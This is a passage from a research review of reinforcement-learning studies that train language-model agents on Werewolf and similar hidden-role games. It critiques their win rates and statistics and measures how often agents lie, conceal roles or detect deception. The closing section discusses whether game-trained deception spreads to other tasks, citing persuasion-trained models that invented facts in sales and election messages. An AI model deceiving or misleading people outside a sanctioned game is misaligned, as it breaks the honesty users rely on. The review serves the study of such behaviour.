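The trained village also did well against nine other models playing the werewolves, with 100 games against each. Its win rate ranged from 72 percent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 percent against Qwen3-4B, and it voted out between 62 and 91 percent of the werewolves. Seven of the nine models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which limits how varied the opponents were. But the village won 94 percent of its games against Qwen3.7-Max, which is much larger than the small models in the study, so its success was not limited to weak opponents.

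This result and the first experiment, in which the Werewolf reward ended at 0.38, do not show that rewarding inference and influence works better than rewarding wins, because the two experiments differ in too many other ways. In the first, the model controlled one player, whose side varied, and could not control most of its teammates' decisions, while in the second it controlled the whole village. Zhang and colleagues do not report a full run in which the whole village trains on wins alone, which would isolate the effect of the reward. The events term also makes the reward similar to one for winning, since a village that removes every werewolf has won.

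Controlling the whole village also changes what the influence term measures, because most of the players who can follow a speaker's suggestion are copies of the speaker. They may follow it because they have learned to vote together, whether or not the argument would convince anyone else. The silent crewmates in Among Us are an extreme case of such a habit, since staying silent beats any imposter who does not know about it. Good results against nine unfamiliar opponents do not rule out a shared habit in Werewolf, because none of those werewolves had a chance to learn the village's habits and imitate them. A test with other models or people as some of the village players would show whether the speeches also persuade players who are not copies of the speaker.

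The werewolves stayed fixed throughout training, so this is not self-play. Werewolves that learned at the same time might have learned to exploit a village that votes as a block, for example by claiming early to be the Seer and directing the block's votes. The researchers acknowledge that training both sides together could produce escalation or cycles that their experiments do not capture.

### The ratings of complete games

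Evaluators also rated whole nine-player games on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had played the village. The average rating for overall value rose from 1.43 for the untrained village to 2.52 for the trained one, and strategic correctness rose from 1.21 to 2.38. The rating for how human the play seemed rose less, from 1.64 to 2.00, and the difference was not statistically significant. Trained players still repeated accusations and abruptly changed their suspects.

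Zhang and colleagues present these as human ratings, but a language model seems to have supplied many of them. They refer to a "scalable evaluator" and repeat the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves. They say they did this because Qwen3.7-Plus overlaps with the evaluator's model family, which would make no sense if all the evaluators were people. The scalable evaluation covers 74 pairs of games, or 148 of the 178 ratings, so people may have given as few as 30. The evaluators read finished games with all the roles revealed, and no one tested the trained village in games with people.

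### Training on wins alone in other studies

He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reward for winning can work. Their paper, *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, responds directly to the unstable results of the first experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B on a six-player version of Werewolf and two other hidden-role games. The model first imitated winning play by stronger models, then learned from wins and losses, with a penalty for unreadable answers. As in the first experiment, it controlled one player among fixed models. Its teammates were copies of the model from the end of the imitation stage, and its opponents used the larger Gemma-3-27B.

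In tests where the model controlled a whole team against Gemma, its win rate across the three games was 33 percent before training, 57 percent after imitation and 81 percent after reinforcement learning. In Werewolf, the villagers all voted for a werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games after reinforcement learning, and won 36 of those. After imitation alone, they did this in 15 games and won 9.

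One reason for the difference may be the number of games used for each update. He and colleagues used 36 starting positions per update and played each one eight times, giving 288 games, 96 of them Werewolf. GRPO compared only games with the same seats and roles, so good play was not marked down because a role was difficult. Starting from an imitation model probably helped too, because more of its games contained sensible play to reinforce. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

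The researchers also trained models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion weights. All three sizes reached 81 or 82 percent on the training games, although the largest had started well ahead. On three games they had not trained on, the smallest won only 37 percent and the other two about 55 percent. Training therefore let the smallest model catch up on familiar games against a familiar opponent, but much of that improvement did not carry over to new games.

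The two sides' gains also differed against a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. Across all six games, reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate on the uninformed majority side from 41 to 57 percent. Its win rate on the hidden side, which includes the werewolves, stayed at 37.5 percent, though it had risen from 52 to 74 percent against Gemma. The model seems to have learned to deceive Gemma in particular.

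*AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from Alibaba. Fu, Liu and colleagues used it to train a model with 14 billion weights on nine-player Werewolf, rewarding only wins apart from a small penalty for illegal moves. They varied how many players the model controlled, and a fixed Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights played the rest.

| Trained players | Win rate before | Win rate after |
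|---|---|---|
| Seer | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| Witch | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| Hunter | 31.9% | 34.5% |
| Seer, Witch and Hunter | 22.9% | 35.9% |
| Whole village side | 23.9% | 41.6% |
| All werewolves | 40.9% | 64.7% |

Training the Witch or the Hunter alone achieved little, as the credit-assignment problem predicts for a player whose most important power works only once. Training the whole village raised its win rate by 17.7 percentage points. This moved a village of small models from far behind to slightly ahead of villages with only one small model, untrained, among much larger teammates. Zhang and colleagues' whole-village training may therefore have succeeded partly because it controlled the whole side, regardless of the reward. Their gain was much larger, but the two studies used different opponents and rules, so the gap does not show how much the other rewards contributed.

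The werewolves gained the most, 23.8 points. Before training, voted-out werewolves tended to confess, but after training they kept up their disguise and continued to protect their partners. In another run, Fu and colleagues trained separate weights for each of the three werewolves, which won 66.5 percent of their games, 1.8 points more than with shared weights. The researchers attribute the gain to the models' more varied speech, but distinguishing a difference that small from chance would take more than 5,000 games with each version.

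### When both sides learn

In all these Werewolf experiments, the trained model's opponents stayed fixed. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead had one model, Qwen3-4B, play every werewolf and every villager while learning from both sides. Winners received a reward of 1 and losers 0, and players who left the game early received only 75 percent of their reward. With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent. The paper gives no such figure for the villagers, so it is unclear whether they improved as much.

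The researchers report that werewolves who survived to the end concealed their identity in 59 percent of interactions, compared with 35 percent for those eliminated earlier. They present this as social intelligence that emerged through training. But the comparison is between surviving and eliminated werewolves in the same games, so it shows only that concealment is associated with survival. Showing that the model learned to conceal its identity would require figures from before training.

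In self-play, one side wins every game however badly everyone plays, so a reward for winning also rewards any nonsense the winner produced. Jiang and colleagues' model sometimes repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages in one speech. They addressed this by starting from the expert games that Ye and colleagues had collected, and by stopping training when the model's output deteriorated. They also had GPT-5 check that every utterance used natural language, contained some reasoning and followed the right format. An utterance that failed received no reward for its turn, even if its speaker won. They report that training easily failed without these measures.

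He and colleagues also tried training both sides, without a language model to check each utterance. After 40 updates, their self-play model won 68.6 percent of its games against Gemma, although it had never faced Gemma in training. The model that trained in one seat against Gemma had reached 68.1 percent. Near update 90, however, the self-play model began to produce text until it hit the length limit, and restarting the run did not help.

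The researchers also compared one-seat training with training a whole team against Gemma. Both methods reached about 80 percent on the training games. On the three unfamiliar games, the one-seat model won 54 percent and the whole-team model about 47 percent. The researchers conclude that training one seat beside fixed teammates generalizes better, but a repeat of the one-seat run won only 38 percent of the unfamiliar games after the same number of updates. The one-seat method's advantage over self-play is clearer, since all twelve one-seat runs finished without collapsing.

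## How much the reported win rates show

When He and colleagues repeated their one-seat training run, the new model won 38 percent of the unfamiliar games, while the first had won 54 percent. That 16-point gap between two runs of the same method is larger than most of the gains reported for trained Werewolf agents. The table compares each of the six main systems with an untrained or less trained version of itself.

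| System | Versions compared | Village | Werewolves | Both sides | Opponents | Games per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker, Wu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 alone → with Thinker | 21 → 30% | 57 → 76% | 33 → 45% | Random mix of five agents | About 600 in total |
| Thinker, Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 alone → with Thinker | 28 → 30% | 72 → 80% | 42.5 → 46.3% | Random mix of five agents | About 600 in total |
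| *Learning to Discuss Strategically* | Gemini picks the tactic → trained policy does | | | 62 → 70% | Gemini players | 30 |
| *Learning to Discuss Strategically* | Gemini picks the tactic → trained policy does | | | 37 → 50% | GPT-4 players | 30 |
| Candidate utterances, Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 picks the candidate → trained policy does | 23 → 30% | 61 → 70% | 42 → 50% | The full agent | Probably 100 per side |
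| LSPO, Xu and colleagues | Iteration 1 → iteration 3 | 18 → 27% | 54 → 73% | 36 → 50% | Iteration 3 | 100 per side |
| Multi-agent KTO, Ye and colleagues | Imitation only → fully trained, 72B | | | 60 → 65% | GPT-4o | 100 |
| Whole-village training, Zhang and colleagues | Start → end of training | 10 → 95% or more | | | Fixed werewolves | Training curve |

The Thinker's village win rates can be calculated from its overall and werewolf win rates, since three of the nine players are werewolves. In the rows for candidate utterances and LSPO, the opponent is the trained agent, so the gain depends only on how badly the weaker version does against it.

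### What 100 games can show

If an agent's true chance of winning is *p*, its win rate over *n* games has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error of a 30 percent win rate over 100 games is √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so 30 wins in 100 games are consistent with a true win rate of roughly 21 to 39 percent. The difference between two such win rates has a larger standard error, about 6 points, because both rates contain errors.

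This is much larger than LSPO's lead as the village. Xu and colleagues report that LSPO won 27 percent of its games in that role, compared with 25 percent for their older agent, which chooses among candidate utterances. Two equally good agents would differ by at least two wins in about four out of five such comparisons. A true difference of 2 percentage points would be twice its standard error only after nearly 4,000 games with each agent.

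The games between these two agents give a slightly better test. The older agent won 25 of 100 games as the village against LSPO's werewolves, and 69 of 100 as the werewolves against LSPO's village. LSPO won the other 106 of the 200 games, or 53 percent. The standard error is about 3 points, so LSPO's true win rate against the older agent could be from 47 to 59 percent.

The evidence for the older agent's trained policy is stronger. One of its main results, a rise in the village's win rate from 23 to 30 percent, looks weak on its own, because two equally good agents would show a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. But Xu and colleagues also tested the same policy with three other language models, and the village gained 12, 5 and 10 percentage points. The four gains average 8.5 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

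Ye and colleagues report 12 wins in 20 games against expert players, which is much less conclusive. The 95 percent interval runs from 39 to 78 percent, and a model with an even chance in every game would win at least 12 of 20 a quarter of the time. The results for each side are even less certain, since 7 wins in 10 games as the werewolves are consistent with a true win rate from 40 to 89 percent. If the model really wins 60 percent of its games, it would take about 100 games to show that it wins more than half.

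These calculations account for luck in the games but not in training. All four tests of the older agent's policy used the same trained network, so they show that this network helps, but another training run might produce a worse one. When Zhang and colleagues trained role inference with four random seeds, the gains ranged from 15 to 36 points. Testing a training method therefore requires several training runs as well as many games.

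### Why win rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Changing the rules alone can shift a win rate by more than most of the gains in the table. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in a game with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four villagers. They ran 500 games under each of four sets of rules.

Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4 percent of games. It did very well with a simple plan in which the Seer revealed itself immediately and the Doctor protected it every night. Banning the Doctor from protecting itself made almost no difference. The village's win rate fell to 60.6 percent when the researchers also fixed the speaking and voting order and stopped eliminating anyone after a tie. It fell to 56.7 percent when they rotated the order instead and banned the Doctor from protecting the same player two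 nights in a row. The players were equally skilled throughout, so the 17-point drop came from the rule changes.

In the seven-player game, by contrast, the village won only 30 percent when Xu and colleagues' trained agent filled every seat. The eight-player game has just one more villager, but this matters more than it may seem. With random votes and no special powers, the village wins 1/12 of seven-player games, or 8 percent. In the eight-player game, seven players remain after the first night, and Migdał's formula gives the village a chance of

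2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35, or 23 percent.

With nine players and three werewolves, the same calculation gives 1/32, or 3 percent. The eight-player game also reveals the roles of eliminated players and allows two rounds of discussion. Gemini 3 Pro is also much newer than GPT-3.5. A 40 percent win rate for the village would be good in the seven-player game but bad in the eight-player one.

The choice of opponent matters even within one game. The win rates of Zhang and colleagues' trained village against other models differed by up to 24 points, almost five times the standard error of the difference.

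The size of a gain also depends on the starting model. The Thinker, for example, helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4, so a method can look better simply because researchers tried it on a weaker model.

Papers also differ in how many seats the agent controls, and Fu and colleagues gained more by training the whole village than by training one role. How often the agent plays each side varies too. An agent in a random seat of a nine-player game is a werewolf a third of the time, while head-to-head tournaments usually split the games evenly between the two sides.

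### Beating one opponent

Ranking models by their win rates against a single fixed opponent can be misleading, even when everything else is equal. In Ye and colleagues' tests of 14B models, the self-play version won 62 percent of its games against the imitation-only model. The imitation-only model won 56 percent against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 56 percent against the self-play version, so each of the three beat one opponent and lost to the other.

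Self-play would appear to have made the model worse if GPT-4o were the only opponent, but much better if the two models only played each other.

This cycle could be due to chance. If each pair of agents played 100 games, a 56 percent win rate is only about one standard error above 50 percent. With three equally strong agents, the three pairings have eight equally likely sets of winners. Two of those sets form a cycle, so chance alone would produce a cycle in a quarter of such tournaments.

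Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among eight prompted models in 31,472 games, but random samples of 1,000 of these games contained about two cycles on average. Most cycles in small Werewolf tournaments may therefore be noise. However, these models had no special training for the game, so none had specialized in beating one opponent as the self-play version had.

A best-response test would estimate an agent's exploitability directly. Researchers would freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. Suppose a village wins 30 percent of its games against ordinary werewolves but only 12 percent against werewolves trained to exploit it. The training has then lowered the village's win rate by 18 percentage points, and a better opponent might lower it further. To compare two agents this way, researchers would have to give each agent's opponent the same amount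 of training.

The experiments with fixed opponents come close to this test, but they test the fixed opponent rather than the trained agent. When Fu and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights to play the werewolves against a fixed village played by a model with 235 billion, the werewolves' win rate rose by 24 points. This shows how much the larger model's village could lose to an opponent that had practised against it. Similarly, the rise in the village's win rate from 10 to 95 percent in Zhang and colleagues' study partly measures the weakness of the fixed werewolves. The trained village's success against nine other models shows that it also learned something more general.

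Exploitability figures for the trained agents come mainly from games small enough to analyse, such as rock-paper-scissors with Spock and Lizard. In full Werewolf, a best-response test would take about as much compute as training another agent.

### How prompted models play now

Most of the opponents in the table date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models have since played Werewolf in public tournaments, using only prompts.

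In 2025 the French startup Foaster ran a tournament among seven models. The six players in each game were two werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers, and they elected a mayor to break ties. One model played the werewolves and another played the village. Each pair of models played 10 games, and The Decoder reports a total of 210. GPT-5 came first by a clear margin, and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, came last.

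Each pair of models played 10 games, so the win rate in a single matchup has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Each model's overall win rate is based on 60 games and has a standard error of about 6 points. This is precise enough to identify a model that is far ahead, but the order in the middle is uncertain.

Two games that Foaster describes show how the same style can work against one opponent and fail against another. In the first, a Seer played by GPT-OSS correctly accused a werewolf played by Grok 4. The werewolf claimed to be the real Seer and said it had found its accuser to be a werewolf. Its partner backed the story, and the last villager helped them vote out the Seer. In the second, Grok 4's werewolves again quickly supported each other, but a village of Qwen3 models noticed the pattern. The village voted out one werewolf, and the Witch poisoned the other.

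The largest tournament is on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched in 2025. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the platform's Werewolf leaderboard on February 2, with results from January 22. The full study by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues followed in September. The study used the eight-player game with the most balanced of the four sets of rules.

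The researchers calculated each model's win rate in every role, then used these figures to set up a second game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses the role that best separates the two models. A model's rating depends on how well it does across the resulting mix of opponents and roles, so it gains little from roles in which every model does about equally well. The researchers used these ratings instead of plain win rates to rank the models because plain win rates depend on which roles each model happened to get.

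Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini came last. On a separate Elo scale, Gemini 3 Pro was 151 points ahead of GPT-5 mini, which corresponds to winning about 70 percent of games when the two were on opposite sides. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were only two points apart, too close to tell which was stronger even with more than 31,000 games.

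Google DeepMind helped create the platform, and the researchers balanced the rules using games played entirely by Gemini 3 Pro, so the benchmark could favour Google's models. The poker results on the same platform suggest no general bias, since GPT-5.2 won the most and Gemini 3 Pro lost money.

Neither tournament included an agent trained for Werewolf, and there are no published results for any of the six systems against today's leading models. Zhang and colleagues came closest in October 2026, but their nine opponents included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Ye and colleagues tested against OpenAI and Anthropic models, but these were from 2024.

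The results against the nine opponents also don't show how much training helped, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how often an untrained village beats each one. Their trained village won almost as often against Qwen3.7-Max as against the far smaller Qwen3-4B. The village's coordinated voting may leave even a capable werewolf few options, or Qwen3.7-Max may not be much better than Qwen3-4B at this role.

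Researchers could answer the larger question by entering a trained agent in Game Arena, whose software is public. The agent would face the same rules and opponents as the prompted models, though it might first need some training on the eight-player rules.

### Scoring decisions against strong human play

Another approach is to judge each decision separately from the result. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Survival* that win rates can hide poor play, as when a werewolf survives by echoing others without helping its side. They compared language models with skilled human players from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show. Their data cover more than 80 games, 48 players and 15 versions of the rules.

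In the speech test, the model sees the public information at a decisive moment and chooses among nine strategies. The correct answer describes what the most valuable player (MVP) did at that point. In the decision test, the model has to cast the same vote as the winning side's MVP and identify the players on the opposing side. The MVP may be a werewolf, so the correct vote can be against an innocent player.

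One question concerns a special werewolf who can kill two players a night once its partners are gone. Only two village players with special powers remain. The werewolf publicly identifies both and hints that a partner should reveal itself. The reveal sacrifices the partner but ends the day immediately, so the werewolves get to kill again before the village can vote. Answering correctly requires inferring that losing a partner speeds up the win.

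The table shows five of the 15 models.

| Model | Speech test | Same vote as the MVP | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 64% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | 36% | 50% |

Eight of the 15 models scored below 50 percent on the speech test. Models generally did well at choosing persuasive statements and worse at spotting or using deception and at weighing alternative actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88 percent on persuasive statements but 64 percent on weighing alternatives. Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's score as close to random, but random guessing among nine answers would score only 11 percent.

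The researchers also replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on the two decision tasks from about 50 to 53 percent. The gain is small, but we would expect it if forceful speeches sometimes mislead the model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the speech test, but this result calls for some caution because the researchers also used the model to write the questions and the wrong answers. It may find its own wrong answers easier to recognize. In the decision test, which needs no invented answers, it came second at matching votes and fifth at identifying opponents.

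The method solves only part of the problem, because an MVP's move may not be the best one and a model that chooses a different but equally good strategy gets no credit. The comparison is most useful for finding specific weaknesses, such as a model that argues fluently but fails to sacrifice a partner when it should.

All 15 models were prompted. The closest test of a trained agent comes from Ye and colleagues, who ran their 72B model on 51 expert games and scored its answers against the players' true roles instead of the experts' choices. The model identified werewolves about as well as the experts, with an F1 score of 0.734 compared with 0.742. The games supplied 484 votes and 5,130 role guesses, far more data than 51 wins and losses. But the votes within a game are not independent, because everyone reacts to the same speeches. The model also only reads finished games, so the test cannot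 show whether its speeches would change anyone's vote.

Voting accuracy may be a poor measure of skill among strong players. In Game Arena, all eight models had similar voting scores even though their ratings clearly differed. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that capable models tend to agree on a target during discussion, so a player's vote often reflects the group's choice more than its own judgment.

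## Whether training to win improves deception and teamwork

A win rate combines how often an agent lies, how often others believe it, how well it detects other players' lies, and how well it plays without lying. A werewolf can win by convincing the village that it is the Seer, or by saying little, choosing good victims at night and voting with the majority while the villagers accuse each other. Training can improve one of the four components and leave the rest unchanged. For example, a werewolf that learns to find and kill the Doctor will win more often even if its speeches are no more convincing.

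Besides wins, the six main systems measured different parts of this:

- The Thinker: how many werewolf speeches avoided obvious slips and, as a training reward, how far villagers mistook a werewolf for the Seer.
- *Learning to Discuss Strategically*: how often untrained GPT-4 chose deceptive tactics, and how many votes the trained agent attracted.
- Candidate utterances, Xu and colleagues: first-night targets, protection and abstentions, which involve no lying.
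- LSPO, Xu and colleagues: how often agents guessed hidden roles correctly, and which kinds of false claim they made.
- Multi-agent KTO, Ye and colleagues: opponents' mistakes, the accuracy of votes and role guesses, and the use of night powers.
- Whole-village training, Zhang and colleagues: the accuracy of role guesses, and how often other players followed a suggested vote.

None of these measures compares how often an agent lied before and after training. The 2024 comparison in which a trained policy chose statements as well as actions comes closest to testing speech alone. The werewolves' win rate rose from 66 to 70 percent, which could be chance.

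### How often agents lie

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) counted lies by having speakers judge their own statements. Untrained models played 100 games, each with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four villagers. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, diverted attention or invented something.

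Werewolves labelled 76 percent of their own statements as deceptive (56 of 74), but villagers labelled 71 percent of theirs the same way (107 of 150), although they have little reason to lie. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often reported hedging and cautious omissions. The label therefore covers both a villager who keeps a suspicion private and a werewolf who invents a night check.

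The paper's totals are also inconsistent. According to its abstract, werewolves deceived in 31 percent of their turns and the games produced 7,320 statements. The breakdown by role covers only 324 statements, about as many as ten games would produce. Neither 31 nor 76 percent is a reliable estimate of how often the werewolves lied.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, instead used an outside judge, Gemini. They ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with four to eight players, all played by the language model Llama 3.2. Gemini then sorted the deceptive utterances into three types: *falsification* (making a false statement), *concealment* (leaving out a relevant fact), and *equivocation* (misleading by being vague). An impostor who has just killed someone might equivocate by saying that it was near the storage room earlier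 but did not really see anything.

Equivocation made up 91.2 percent of these utterances, falsification 2.2 percent and concealment 0.7 percent. Gemini could not classify the rest. On a sample of 50 utterances, its labels matched human judgments 86 percent of the time. None of the listed categories covers honest statements, so a sincere but vague remark could count as equivocation. The result shows that outright lies were rare in these games, but it is weaker evidence that the players meant their vague statements to deceive.

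Equivocating more did not change an agent's odds of winning. Falsification was associated with slightly lower odds, but it was so rare that the study could have missed a real effect. Agents equivocated more in games where the group ejected more players, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and therefore more statements of every kind.

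Llama's impostors in Among Us behaved very differently from LSPO's trained werewolves, who learned to invent the results of night checks. The difference may come from the game as much as from training. Among Us has no Seer whose reports an impostor can fake, and the crew can win by finishing its tasks without identifying an impostor.

### How often others believe them

In *WOLF*, every listener also judged each statement and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The program combined these scores into a running suspicion of each player:

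new suspicion = 0.7 · latest score + 0.3 · old suspicion.

If a listener's suspicion of player 3 stands at 0.4 and player 3's next statement scores 0.9, it rises to 0.75.

Listeners were only slightly better than chance at recognizing deception. They would rate a random deceptive statement as more suspicious than a random honest one 55 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agarwal and colleagues emphasize precision, the share of flagged statements that were deceptive, which was 71 to 73 percent. But the speakers had labelled about 70 percent of all statements as deceptive, so flagging every statement would have given a precision of about 70 percent.

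The Doctor attracted the most suspicion, 61 percent on average, followed by the Seer at 55, the werewolves at 53 and the villagers at 48. The Doctor and the Seer have secrets to protect, and their caution seems to make them look guilty. Suspicion of the Seer fell from 57 to 49 percent after it revealed what it knew.

In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, listeners flagged 58 percent of omissions, 51 percent of statements without deception and 40 percent of invented claims. These figures contradict the study's conclusion that omissions tend to escape notice while listeners catch inventions more reliably. The sample included only 28 inventions, so the 40 percent figure is uncertain. If the pattern is real, a werewolf rewarded for surviving the vote has a reason to invent claims, since they attract less suspicion than omissions.

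*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o with 28 games played by people recruited online. In each of the GPT-4o games, the model played two mafia members and eight bystanders without special powers, who could speak at any time during a discussion of two and a half minutes. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts from both sets of games, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named the two players in each game it thought were mafia.

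| | Games among models | Games among people |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia member identified | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Expected from random guesses | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both mafia members identified | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Expected from random guesses | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude from thin evidence that language models deceive better than people do. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, which made guessing easier. The detector beat random guessing by 14.5 percentage points on the models' games and 18.3 on the human games, a gap of less than 4 points. It read each game again after every day, so the percentages come from 111 partial transcripts of the 35 model games and 87 of the 28 human games. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the gap would be smaller than one standard error. After the fourth day, the detector did better on the models' games, but only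 eight or nine games of each kind lasted that long.

The study also counts everything a mafia member says as a lie, so it measures how well the mafia blend in, whether or not they say anything false. Blending in may be easier when all ten players are copies of one model and share the same style. The transcripts also differ in length, with nearly 30,000 words in a typical game among models and about 430 in one among people.

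### What a trained werewolf's wins can show

In *WOLF*, werewolves with no training for the game won 70 games, the village won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. Their listeners could barely tell deception from honesty, and werewolves win most games when the village votes at random. A werewolf can therefore usually win without convincing anyone of a false story, as long as it keeps the discussion from helping the village vote better than chance.

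One of the clearest changes in trained werewolves' speech is that they stopped giving themselves away. In LSPO, for example, the cluster of accidental confessions disappeared. Concealing their role better can raise the win rate a great deal without making their lies any more believable.

Other gains depend on the opponent. In He and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised the hidden side's win rate against the model it trained against but not against a new opponent. An agent that had become a better liar in general should have gained against both. Ye and colleagues' count of opponents' mistakes has a similar limitation, because GPT-4o made all the mistakes and was also in the training pool.

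Even a direct measure of influence does not show how the agent achieved it. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to steer votes, its speeches became longer in all four runs. DeepSeek-7B improved more with a smaller increase in length, and two other models improved slightly with almost no increase in length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might succeed through evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or a weakness of the models it faces. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep a trained werewolf's kills and votes but replace its speeches with those of the untrained model. They could then remove only the false claims and measure how much of the remaining advantage disappears.

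### Whether training helps detect lies

Ye and colleagues say their model can detect strategic deception as well as use it. Its F1 score for identifying werewolves in the held-back expert games was 0.734, compared with 0.552 for the same model without Werewolf training. But the model that had only imitated experts scored the same, so training on judged moves did not improve this score.

Training can improve detection when the reward targets it, as Zhang and colleagues showed with their reward for role guesses. Their trained village had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.64 against the nine models it later faced. A villager in a nine-player game who names three of the eight others at random would average 0.375. Across the nine opponents, the village's win rate had a correlation of 0.91 with these scores and 0.49 with its influence on votes. Nine opponents are too few to establish that detection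 matters more than influence, and werewolves who hide badly are easier to identify and easier to beat.

Identifying werewolves is also a different skill from detecting lies. A player can find a werewolf from the votes and the night's victims without judging any statements, or recognize a false claim without knowing who made it or why. *WOLF* tests how well listeners judge individual statements, but its results come from untrained models. Giving village players the same test before and after training would show whether they get better at detecting lies as they get better at guessing roles.

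### Known partners and unknown ones

Werewolves know their partners from the start, but they have to help each other without showing it. Both the Thinker's werewolves and Grok 4's gave themselves away by acting together too openly. Villagers have to find their teammates before they can cooperate, and they risk either helping the werewolves by trusting the wrong player or ignoring what the Seer has learned by trusting nobody.

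Zhang and colleagues' whole-village training makes this easier, because every teammate is a copy with familiar habits. Evaluators' average rating for influence and coordination rose from 1.54 to 2.70 out of 5. In the games against nine unfamiliar models, other players followed a villager's intended vote 58 to 73 percent of the time. If this figure counts werewolves as possible followers, it could mean almost perfect agreement within the village. After one death on the first night, a villager has four teammates and three werewolf opponents, so if all four teammates follow its vote and no werewolf does, the rate is only 4/7, or 57 percent.

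These tests changed the opponents but kept the teammates the same. A different test would train the village twice from separate starting points and then build teams with players from both runs. Suppose each unmixed village wins 90 percent of its games and the mixed villages win 60 percent. The 30-point drop would come from habits that only players from the same run share, such as always supporting the first player who claims to be the Seer. If the mixed villages also won 90 percent, the players would have learned to work with partners they had not trained with.

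A few studies come closer to this. In Xu and colleagues' games with six people, every teammate of the trained agent was human. As a werewolf with a human partner, the trained agent had a win rate 13 percentage points higher than the prompted agent's, a difference of nearly two standard errors. On the village side, where it first had to work out which people to trust, its win rate was 7 points higher, only about one standard error. The evidence for teamwork with strangers is therefore weaker for the village side, where teamwork is harder. Even the gain as a werewolf may come from deceiving the five people on the village side rather than from cooperating with the human partner.

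Ye and colleagues trained in games that mixed different models on the same team, so their model had to deal with unfamiliar habits from the start. In their 30 games with mixed teams of people and agents, it did about as well as the people, but its win rate combines both sides and so does not show how well it cooperated as a villager. Their comparison between self-play and training with varied partners measures how well the models dealt with new opponents rather than how well they worked with teammates, because one model controlled each whole side in the test games.

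Research on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, faces the same issue. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints, so a pair can do well by agreeing on what each hint means. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on a small version of Hanabi, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker. The model improved at a harder version of Hanabi that it had not trained on, playing with a copy of itself. Its score shows that its understanding of hints carried over to a larger game, but not whether another player would understand its hints.

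### Whether the habits leave the game

Ye and colleagues compare their model's lies to bluffing in poker. They write that deception is an accepted part of the game and that such bluffs are "fundamentally different from real-world deception". They also say that researchers should make sure these abilities stay in games, and they restrict the model to research use. The analogy is a good argument that lying in Werewolf is harmless, but only an experiment can show whether a model trained to lie in the game also lies outside it.

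Self-play training might teach a model to lie only when a game gives it a role that requires lying, because the same model plays both sides and the prompt always tells it which role it has. It practises honest reporting as the Seer as well as false reporting as a werewolf.

But it could also learn something broader, such as saying whatever gets others to act in its favor. For example, the crewmates trained by Sarkar and colleagues sometimes invented evidence, even though their side gains from the truth, because false evidence could also earn the speaking reward.

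El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a similar reward outside games. They trained two models, with about 8 billion weights each, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou instructed the model to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check its writing against the source material.

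The table shows the share of messages with false or misleading content before and after training with text feedback.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3% | 2.3 → 2.6% |
| Election messages | 5.7 → 7.2% | 5.1 → 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8% | 7.8 → 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, it raised the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80.

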